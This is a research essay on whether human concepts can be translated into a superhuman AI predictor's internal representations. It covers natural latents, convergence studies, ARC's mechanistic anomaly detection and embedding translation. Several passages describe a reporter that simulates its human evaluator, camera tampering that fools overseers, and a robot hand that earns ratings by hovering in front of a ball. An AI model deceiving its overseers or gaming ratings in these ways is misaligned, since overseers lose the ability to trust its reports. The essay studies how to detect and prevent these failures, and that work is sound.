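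As models grow, researchers can still read familiar quantities from them and sometimes control them, but these quantities account for a smaller share of what the model contains. Some of the rest has nothing to do with the world. MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that follow the mesh of points on which the network represents the globe, often regardless of the weather. Someone who didn't know about the mesh might mistake such a feature for an unknown atmospheric pattern. Other GraphCast features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among the network's inputs or outputs. The network may have learned something useful here, but so far the only evidence is a correlation.

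Researchers can still run part of the causal test on a feature with no name, by removing it and seeing whether the forecasts get worse, and in which situations. But without knowing what the feature stands for, they can't use a physical law to predict how the forecasts should change.

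## Is there reason to expect that a translation exists?

A feature in a network may lack a name because nobody has worked out what it stands for, or because people have no concept that matches it. An overseer could tolerate many unmatched features if the model's activations still determined the things people care about, such as where the diamond is. Whether the activations would do so depends partly on how AI systems learn and partly on the world they learn about.

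The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks very different minds would probably end up using roughly the same high-level summaries of the physical world, because the world itself favours certain summaries. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### What survives in a gas

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) uses the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each one increases it tenfold, an observer who knew the starting velocities to 20 decimal places instead of ten could follow each molecule for only ten more collisions, which take about a billionth of a second in ordinary air.

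Collisions between gas molecules in a box do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, nothing else about the starting state helps to predict the gas. An observer can use these three numbers to calculate how common each molecular speed is, but cannot predict the gas in more detail. This limit comes from the gas, so it applies equally to a person, an alien and a superintelligence.

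This is a good argument about gases. To extend it to diamonds and thieves, Wentworth needs a general account of what makes a summary like energy special.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives such an account. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, such as the molecules in two separate regions of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

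Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that if we know Λ, neither part provides further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any reasonably large region gives the same temperature, and once we know it, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in another.

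Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. The two latents may still be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part has a short proof when the latents are discrete. Given any value of Bob's latent, let p be the probability that Alice's latent equals a. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals a exactly when f₁(X₁) = a, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) = a, so the probability that both equations hold is p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so this probability is also p × p. Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1 for every a, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

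The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Bob could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice and Bob flip one of these coins in two batches of 1,000. Alice describes the coin by its kind. This is very nearly a natural latent, because either batch is enough to identify the kind almost with certainty and the flips are independent once the kind is known. Bob has never heard of the two kinds and describes the coin by how the metal is distributed inside it. If Bob's description fully explains why the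 two batches resemble each other, it must also determine which kind of coin it is.

Wentworth and Lorell's own example uses a coin whose chance of landing heads, called its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The median of a batch of tosses is whichever of heads and tails was more common. Two batches usually have the same median, but their medians may differ if the bias is close to one half. After seeing one batch, an observer has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's median, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair toss. An approximate version of the theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about twice that, or 0.12 bits.

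The translation works only from the bias to the median. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both give mostly heads, so the median doesn't determine the bias. The bias itself is only roughly natural, because a batch of 1,000 flips doesn't determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded number no longer accounts for everything the batches have in common.

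### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the further claim that they usually do, at least approximately, for the concepts that matter. Evidence for this claim can only come from studying the world and the models trained on it, not from the proof.

The theorem also assumes that both parties make the same predictions about the observations, but a superhuman predictor is useful because it predicts better than its overseer. The theorem could still apply to ordinary situations where the two agree, though an overseer most needs a translation where their predictions differ.

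Another assumption is that the parties agree on how to divide their observations into parts, and this choice can determine which concept is natural. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are recordings from two cameras in the vault, and a thief might fool both with perfect pictures. Neither recording then reveals where the diamond is, so its location fails the redundancy condition. Both recordings do show that there seems to be a diamond on the pedestal, which is what a human simulator would report.

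Even when every condition holds, the translation may be useless in practice. For a frictionless spring, let X₁ and X₂ be the full state of the mass at two different times. Each determines the other, so the state is a natural latent. The theorem therefore guarantees that position and velocity are functions of whatever latent another model uses to link the two times, such as the sum u and difference w, or the energy and phase. But the same guarantee would hold for a model that stored the state in encrypted form, and people might be unable to find the function that decrypts it.

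Wentworth acknowledges this gap. Natural latents indicate which information a model needs to pass around, but reveal much less about how the model will represent it. They may also identify the variables in a law without giving the law. For a gas, they identify energy, volume and particle number, but not the equation that relates these to pressure.

### A translation that nobody has to write down

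Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make a stronger assumption about the form of the translation and get a more practical result. They start from a common problem in training AI with human ratings. People rate what they believe happened, and their beliefs can be wrong. In an early experiment they describe, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

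Let h(e) be a list of how strongly each human concept applies to a course of events e, and let m(e) be the model's activations for the same events. A linear ontology translation is a linear function T such that

T(m(e)) = h(e) for all possible events e

People see only an observation o, such as a video, and form beliefs h′(o) about which concepts apply. Lang and Forré also want activations m′(o) that represent these beliefs, mistakes included, in the same code:

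T(m′(o)) = h′(o) for all observations o

If T exists, an overseer can benefit from it without knowing what it is. In the robot example, let g be 1 if the hand is holding the ball, and let f be 1 if it is merely in front. Suppose that the model stores a = g + f and b = g − f. People rate two videos:

| What the person believes | a | b | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand is holding the ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
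| The hand is only in front of the ball | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The only weighted sum of a and b that fits both ratings is a/2 + b/2. In a misleading video, the hand is only in front of the ball, but a person rates the video 1. The activations for what actually happened are a = 1 and b = −1, so the same formula gives the correct rating, 0, without anyone having to work out what a and b mean.

Without the second row of the table, the formula "rating = a" would also fit, and it would reward the hand for hovering. Lang and Forré's method therefore requires some videos in which people recognise the problem. More generally, people must notice each possible kind of failure at least some of the time.

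The method also assumes that a person's rating is a weighted sum of the concepts they believe apply. It needs activations that represent what people believe, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest getting these activations by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it.

They expect T to exist because researchers have found many human concepts stored linearly in large models, and because future models will be very capable. But a model can be capable without storing human concepts linearly, like the spring predictor that stores energy and phase.

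### Do trained models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in design and training data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

In a common test, researchers show the same objects to two networks and find each object's nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the objects whose activations are most similar to its own. If the neighbours are mostly the same in both networks, the representations are locally aligned. Global measures instead compare the arrangement of all the objects.

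Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins from five datasets. Some models receive the positions of atoms in space, and others receive a molecule's structure written as a line of text. Models of these two types were more closely aligned than any pair of language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's.

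Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers took the activations from the last layer before the output, where two models that both predict energy well must encode something close to the energy. But this can't explain why the text-based models, which were not trained on energies, also aligned with the others.

The exceptions matter to an overseer because they show that a model can be accurate without using the shared representation. MACE-OFF, for example, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were not much like those of the other good models. It did worse on a more varied test, so Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution specific to a narrow range of chemistry.

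Models' representations can also align because the models have all failed to learn the same things. When the researchers gave materials models large molecules unlike those in their training data, almost all of them performed badly, yet they represented nearly the same information. An overseer who treated agreement between models as a sign of truth would have trusted them more on these molecules, even though they performed worse.

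Finally, every model in the study received atoms as input, as coordinates or chemical symbols, except the protein models, which received chains of amino acids or their structures. The study is therefore evidence that models organise familiar units of matter in similar ways, but not that they would learn those units without being given them.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing more in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the objects in one network, so that the pairs no longer matched, to measure how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared, but objects' neighbours still matched across networks. Shi, Han and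 colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, respond that the correction itself can remove global convergence when applied to the best score over many layers, and they consider the question open.

It is also unclear how useful agreement about neighbours is for translation. Early evidence from astronomy was encouraging. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on observations of galaxies. Linear probes tended to recover physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass, better from models that agreed more about neighbours.

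*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which gave models images of the same galaxies from a ground-based telescope and from the James Webb Space Telescope. The two sets of representations agreed on which galaxies were neighbours more than chance would explain. The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates how far away it is. The probes had an average R² of 0.50 on images from the telescope they were fitted on. They always did worse than guessing the average redshift when applied to the other telescope's images without refitting, with a median R² of −1.43.

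The spring shows how this can happen. Suppose one network stores x and v, and another stores −x and v. Every state has the same neighbours in both, but a probe that reads position perfectly from the first network will get its sign wrong in the second, and its R² will fall from 1 to −3. The translation here is just a minus sign, but someone still has to find it. Duraphe and colleagues' result therefore rules out a shared linear code for redshift in these models, but it doesn't rule out a translation.

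This is a problem for Lang and Forré's proposal, though, because their method needs this kind of transfer. It fits a formula to activations that represent what people believe, then applies that formula to activations that represent what happened. The astronomy models were not trained to use one code for both telescopes, and a developer could try training a model to do so. But the results suggest that a common code will not appear just because two sets of activations describe the same things.

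### The expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects natural abstraction to fail where it matters most. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes Yudkowsky describing AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks this belief explains most of their disagreement.

Wentworth considers an extreme case in which nobody could translate human concepts faithfully into a model's ontology. Developers could not make an AI follow instructions reliably, because nothing in the model would match what the words meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would care about its own version of "humans" and might replace us with something that fit that version better. Interpretability could offer only rough correlations that would break down in new situations. In that case, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts about 10–20%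 probability on Yudkowsky being basically right about natural abstraction.

Wentworth adds that Yudkowsky probably has a less absolute view, that a translation would exist but would be very long when written in the model's terms. This worry is more plausible, and the theorem about natural latents doesn't address it, because the theorem puts no limit on a translation's length.

The quoted passage doesn't provide much evidence, because the fact that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking shows only that people didn't know the model's concepts, not that the concepts were alien. Replying to Wentworth, Yudkowsky wrote that finding thoughts about electrons in an AI would not be surprising, and that the mismatch should be worse for concepts that depend on a mind's own workings. Yudkowsky also guessed that their main disagreement was about whether developers could train an AI to pursue a chosen goal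 even if a good translation existed.

One reader objected that an AI with a completely alien ontology could not understand human books, so it would have to rediscover science from scratch. This is a fair reason to doubt that translation would fail completely. But a model could learn human concepts only to predict what people write, and use different concepts to predict the world. It would then contain our concept of a diamond, but might not connect it to its own representation of the object in the vault.

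### Does physics itself have one natural description?

Further objections come from the philosophy of physics. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists usually group its possible detailed states into larger classes, a step called coarse-graining. The laws of motion do not determine the grouping, so another observer might group the states differently and arrive at different concepts.

This objection is right about entropy but mostly does not apply to the gas argument, because energy, particle number and volume do not depend on any grouping. Observers do have to choose a time scale, however. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit at room temperature for years, and over that time the amount of each gas is useful to know. A spark turns them into water, after which the separate amounts no longer describe what is in the box. But two observers who ask about the same parts of the system over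 the same period should still find the same natural latents, if there are any.

A related objection is that temperature corresponds to different things in different systems. Light in a hot oven has a temperature, but it contains no molecules, and the oven walls constantly absorb and emit it, so the number of particles isn't conserved. Translation is still possible, but a formula for calculating temperature from the details of a gas could fail for light. An overseer would have to recheck a translation whenever the underlying system changed.

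The deepest objection concerns the limits that connect physical theories. Physicists often describe an older theory as what remains of a newer one when some quantity becomes negligible. Ray optics, for instance, is supposed to be wave optics with a very short wavelength. But many of these limits are singular, which means that the newer theory does not turn smoothly into the older one. Take two overlapping waves that produce a brightness of

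I(x) = 1 + cos(x/s)

at position x, where s is proportional to the wavelength. Ray optics predicts a steady brightness of 1. As s shrinks, however, the brightness at a typical point does not settle down to 1. It keeps swinging between 0 and 2. Only the average over a small patch approaches 1, since over a patch of width w the cosine averages at most 2s/w. A translation from waves to rays therefore has to specify the size of the patch, which neither theory supplies.

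Ray optics and wave optics can also disagree outright. Curved surfaces often focus light into bright lines, like those at the bottom of a cup. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness there, while wave optics predicts fine fringes of finite brightness. If such disagreements are common, models that work at different scales might have ontologies that can't be combined into one.

This objection does not refute Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which applies only where two models make the same predictions. The two theories make different predictions on the bright lines, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation there. Away from the lines, and for a camera whose pixels are much wider than the fringes, the theories agree and translation is easy. Singular limits count against the broader hypothesis because they show that even well-understood theories can fail to correspond in some regions. An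 overseer would want to know where those regions are before relying on a translation.

### Shared world or shared data?

Models might also converge because they learn from the same human-made data. People choose what to photograph, and they write about the world in human terms. Two models trained on such data could agree with each other, and with us, even if not every mind would arrive at the same concepts.

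Evidence from language models partly supports this explanation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were.

The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared data rather than to a common model of reality. Edamadaka and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same design but different training data.

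If models converge mainly because they share training data, they could converge less once developers train them on something else, such as raw sensor readings or results from AI-designed experiments. An overseer could not then assume that a method for reading today's models would work on later ones.

Simulated physics could help separate the two explanations, because the experimenter controls both the law and the sensors. One simulated world could have a clear natural latent, like the energy of a gas, while another could have no short summary of what its distant parts have in common. Researchers could train networks with different designs and sensors on each world. If the networks converged only in the world with the natural latent, this would support Wentworth's hypothesis. If they converged equally in both, the cause would more likely be something the networks shared.

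## Can a translation be found without relying on human answers?

Even if a translation exists, training a reporter on human answers may not find it. Friedl and colleagues proved that training based only on a reporter's behaviour can't rule out one that simulates its evaluator. They suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide the feedback. An objection from mathematical logic applies even to reporters guaranteed to translate from the predictor's activations.

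### Cheap truth

In logic, an interpretation links each word of a language to an object or property in a chosen collection of things. A sentence is true under the interpretation if the linked objects have the linked properties. A reporter that reads activations is an interpretation in this sense, because it links words such as "diamond" to patterns in the network. Training it on human answers amounts to searching for an interpretation under which those answers are true.

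Such dictionaries are easy to find in a large network. If a layer has 4,000 activations and people have answered a yes-or-no question about 1,000 videos, some linear probe will fit all 1,000 answers perfectly, unless the activations for one video are an exact weighted sum of those for the others. Some probe would also fit perfectly if the people had answered by tossing coins, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe has found the diamond.

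The intended interpretation links "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds. A scrambled one might link it to the predictor's representation of eggs, if eggs happen to fit the same sentences. Nobody can ask the predictor whether a sentence is translated correctly, the way someone translating between two human languages can ask speakers of both.

More answers rule out most scrambled dictionaries, because a dictionary that matches the answers by coincidence will eventually fail to match one. But one kind of reporter can fit any amount of data. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. This reporter, called a "Gödelizer", first works out what a person would answer, then constructs a dictionary for the predictor's activations that makes that answer true.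 It gives the same answers as a human simulator, although formally it translates from the activations every time.

A Gödelizer will usually need a new dictionary for each case, so developers could exclude many of them by requiring one short dictionary for all cases, such as a single linear probe. But if the predictor also models people, a short dictionary could still link "diamond" to the predictor's record of what people will believe, which would recreate the original human simulator. The logical objection therefore applies mainly to large, flexible reporters.

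One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts. The experts would describe what small parts of the predictor do, and the reporter would learn to do the same for larger parts. However, the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts make. Nobody can yet interpret a large network this thoroughly, either.

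Another approach is to follow concepts through training, an idea borrowed from the philosophy of language. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and passed it on. Structure alone may not determine what something represents. Without labels, a diagram of planets around a star could be mistaken for an old-fashioned picture of an atom. But if developers know that the next batch of training data introduces cats, they can look for the part of the network that forms in response, label it, and track it as the network changes.

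The chain of labels could break if the network suddenly reorganised its concepts, as happens in scientific revolutions. Physics would be a good domain for measuring how often this happens. An experimenter could add friction to the training data at a chosen moment, label whatever concept the network forms, and check whether the label still fits when training ends.

### Two sensors and a glider

The Alignment Research Center has tried to do without labels by looking for the reason behind a regularity in the predictor's outputs. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* presents this approach as a thought experiment.

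The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

The scientists in the thought experiment know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", but they don't know what it is made of.

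They then train a model to generate sensor readings like the ones they have seen. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would record. Its output contains the same surplus of A–B pairs, so something inside the model should correspond to gliders.

To find it, the scientists look for a heuristic argument. Like a proof, a heuristic argument goes through a computation step by step, but it produces an estimate rather than a certainty. It treats events as independent unless there is a specific reason not to. The crudest version treats all cells as independent, in which case the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. This version includes nothing that would relate the sensors to each other, so it doesn't explain the surplus.

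A better argument adds a specific chain of events:

1. The five cells of a glider appear by chance in the starting grid, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules take it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.

The estimate for A–B pairs is now about 0.004% of steps, which is 40 times the figure for independent sensors and 40% of the true rate. It is rough because it ignores gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way.

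The argument also provides a test for new A–B pairs. An algorithm can check the model's simulated grid to see whether the five cells appeared and the path stayed clear. If so, a glider caused the pair; otherwise, it was a coincidence or had some other cause. Nobody has to label the pairs or even understand that a glider is a pattern of five cells.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. In the training data, the diamond stays in place and the cameras show it. An algorithm would look for an explanation of why the predictor so often predicts such videos, and this explanation should involve the diamond. If a new plan leads to an equally good video that the explanation doesn't cover, the system would raise an alarm.

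People still have to supply training cases that are free of tampering and choose which regularity the algorithm should explain, such as the agreement between cameras. But they never have to answer questions about cases where the camera footage might be misleading.

### Acorns, special cases and guns

A realistic explanation of the A–B pairs would include more than one cause. The two sensors sometimes fire together by coincidence, and an "acorn", a small pattern that grows for a long time, might occasionally set off both. A detector that accepted every cause in the explanation would mistake acorns for gliders.

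The Alignment Research Center proposes searching for arguments that leave out the rare causes. Suppose that gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, that acorns explain the rest, and that the scientists accept any argument that explains at least 99.9%. An argument that leaves out acorns is then acceptable. The detector flags a new pair if any acceptable argument doesn't cover it, so it always flags a pair caused by an acorn.

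This rule can flag any new case, because every case has some property R that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from the sensors. The glider argument can be split into one part for grids with R and another for grids without it. Without the first part, the argument still explains almost all of the training correlation, but it no longer covers the new case. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to prevent this by counting a case as covered if the reasoning never relies on R being absent. Alternatively, they could start from one argument and only allow parts of it to be removed.

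Glider guns, which are patterns that emit a stream of gliders, cause a different kind of false alarm. The original argument includes only gliders that form by chance in the starting grid, so it doesn't cover a glider that came from a gun, even though that glider is real.

The same mistake could make an alarm in the vault useless. Suppose a thief sends in a swarm of tiny robots, and the security system builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond drops back onto its pedestal. The diamond is safe, but for a reason unlike anything in the training data. It is hard to see how to define "the usual reason" so that it includes this rescue but excludes a picture in front of the camera.

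The proposed repair is to look for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings. A gun causes both A and B to fire, but so does the glider that travels between them, and the glider comes later. The detector would consider every argument that explains three things:

- the A–B correlation in the training data
- why A fired in the new case
- why B fired in the new case

The detector would flag the new pair if any of these arguments failed to explain why A and B fired as a pair. When a glider comes from a gun, an argument can explain why B fired only by establishing that a glider passed A and met no debris. To explain the training correlation, the argument must also include the step from such a glider to an A–B pair. Together, these two steps explain the new pair wherever its glider came from. If one glider crossed A and a different one crossed B, an argument could explain each firing separately,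 so the detector would flag the pair.

This sounds plausible, but it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case. The Alignment Research Center thinks one of its methods might give such a correlation a meaning, but is not sure this fix would work.

Defining things by their causes also has odd results. An exact atomic copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because a copying machine, rather than the usual biology, explains why its colour, shape and flavour occur together. The Alignment Research Center came to regard this as the right answer. The equivalent answer would be wrong for most quantities in physics, since a moving mass has momentum whatever set it in motion. An experimenter could therefore test the repair by setting springs in motion in ways absent from training and checking whether the detector still recognised their momentum.

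Researchers at the center have also considered using the fragility of tampering to detect it. Removing half the steps from a plan that tampers with two cameras may leave one showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Doing the same to an honest plan might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. This test fails when the thief is the one tampering, because an honest system then has to defend both cameras, and removing half of that defence also makes them disagree.

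### Where the programme stands

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out the original plan in three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether an explanation covers a particular case. It identified the search for explanations as the main technical risk.

The center hoped that finding an explanation would take no more computation than training and running the model. The glider example gives some support to this. The pattern that explains a correlation could be far more complicated than the rules of the game, which fit into about 200 bits. But gliders only matter because they often appear by chance in the model's random grids, so a search through random grids should find them about as quickly as the model does.

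In 2025, the Alignment Research Center moved to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*: estimating a network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same length of time. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, but its structure gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, a mechanistic estimator counts those 100 results and still uses 0 as the average for the untested inputs.

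This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding such a disaster by chance would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew about the three failures, and that they were independent, could estimate each probability from about a million trials and multiply the results.

The explanations in this programme could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them. If this worked, an overseer could check a model without understanding its ontology, but people would still learn nothing about its concepts.

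So far, the clearest success is for networks that have not been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. For example, a single unit might output its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

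In a deep network, the values no longer follow a bell curve after the first layer. Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore tracks each layer's averages, how its values vary together, and further corrections called cumulants, then calculates how the next layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. They also proved, for units that compute polynomials, that this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when the depth is fixed and the errors are small enough.

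This is a real advance in estimation, but a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no concept of a diamond to find. Trained networks have structure that the algorithm would need to be given. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, describes a plan to detect this structure as training adds it. The argument for detecting it during training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were scrambled like this, nobody could feasibly understand it by inspecting it, but somebody who had watched it form might. This is a stronger argument for following a network through training than the one about Neptune.

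According to the same account, the center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, there is a significant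 chance this will become clear within six to twelve months.

The test that would tell a diamond from a picture of one is still a thought experiment, but physics may be a good place to try it. Wu and colleagues mention simulated physical environments as a setting where researchers can specify inputs exactly, as their methods require.

### Proving that one physics reduces to another

A proposal from May 2026 treats the predictor as a physical theory. Researchers would state the human theory of the world formally, then prove that the predictor's theory reduces to it under normal conditions. The proof would provide the translation. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power because the aim is to find out whether this is possible in principle.

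The model for it is general relativity, which reduces to Newton's theory of gravity when gravity is weak and objects move slowly. Einstein's theory has no gravitational force. Instead, mass curves space and time, so that clocks run more slowly near a heavy object. At a distance r from a mass M, a clock at rest runs at approximately this fraction of its normal rate, where c is the speed of light:

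clock rate ≈ 1 − GM/(rc²)

The theory predicts that a slow object accelerates towards places where clocks run more slowly:

acceleration ≈ −c² × (change in clock rate per unit of distance) = −GM/r²

Deriving Newton's law from general relativity provides a dictionary entry, in which Newton's gravitational acceleration corresponds to a difference in clock rates of about one part in 10¹⁶ per metre of height at the Earth's surface. The derivation also shows that the entry stops working near a black hole, where the approximations fail.

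A proof of this kind would have a large advantage over training on examples because it would apply to every state within its range, including thefts that nobody had thought of. A perfect picture in front of a camera obeys ordinary physics, so the translation would cover it just as it covers the diamond.

The proposal lists three obstacles:

- The predictor may mix high-level and low-level variables.
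- It may use several models of physics at once.
- It may rely on rules of thumb instead of laws.

Experiments on small networks suggest that all three problems are realistic. GraphCast mixes features for cyclones with features for its own mesh, and the transformers trained on orbits mixed ellipses with forces. A network that only continues ellipses has no law of gravity to reduce to Newton's, at least not one that would work for a system with three stars. The proposal suggests that a sufficiently clever form of reduction might handle these problems automatically, but gives no method. Such a reduction would also have to handle the singular limits that connect many physical theories.

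Another difficulty is that there may be more than one reduction. The proposal argues that there should be a single standard way to match two theories, because otherwise human physics would not be grounded in anything. A spring is a counterexample if we look only at the law. With mass and stiffness both equal to 1, the law is

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −x

Now define X = v and V = −x. Then

dX/dt = V

dV/dt = −X

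The law has exactly the same form for velocity as for position, so a proof based on the law alone could translate the predictor's velocity as "position". People would notice the mistake only if they compared the translation with a camera's readings. A predictor outputs sensor readings that people already understand, so a reduction should have to match those readings as well as the laws.

Even a correct reduction would leave open which physical facts a human word covers. If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. Nobody would mind if a diamond became its mirror image. To treat the two cases differently, an overseer has to know what people want from a dog and from a diamond, which a theory of physics doesn't include.

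### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

So far, the most successful translations found without human answers are between two AI models. A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different encoders produce incompatible embeddings. Researchers can easily learn to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's if they have embeddings of the same passages from both.

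Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without such pairs. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from each encoder, all of different passages. It converts both kinds into a shared set of variables and from there into either encoder's format. Training rewards the following:

- **Realism.** A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
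- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that goes into the shared variables and back to its own format should be unchanged.
- **Round trips.** An embedding translated into the other format and back should also be unchanged.
- **Preserved similarities.** Two passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues embedded the same passages with both encoders, translated one set, and checked whether each translation was closest to the right embedding out of 8,192. Five encoders give 20 ordered pairs. In six, the embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so these pairs are poor evidence for the method. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched between 82% and 100% of the time.

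The translators did worse on text unlike the Wikipedia passages and search queries they had learned from. They still worked well on most tweets, but on medical records, accuracy for one pair of encoders fell from 84% to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. An overseer would need some way to recognise the best result without an answer key.

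A simpler method makes it easier to see why translation works at all. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each encoder's embeddings into clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to one another. Suppose that there are three clusters in each space, with these similarities:

| First encoder | Similarity | Second encoder | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and politics | 0.1 | Clusters 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
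| Sport and medicine | 0.3 | Clusters 1 and 3 | 0.1 |
| Politics and medicine | 0.5 | Clusters 2 and 3 | 0.3 |

Only one matching of topics to clusters fits. Politics is cluster 1, because it belongs to both the most similar pair and the least similar pair. Medicine is then cluster 2, and sport is cluster 3. The method uses many such clusters as landmarks, fits a linear map close to a rotation, and then refines the map. It matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, and runs on an ordinary processor.

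If topics that were similar in one encoder's space were not similar in the other's, the method would still return the best match it could find, but that match might be wrong. If all three similarities were equal, all six possible matchings would fit equally well. Translation without pairs therefore requires the two spaces to have the same shape, and that shape must be irregular enough that only one matching fits.

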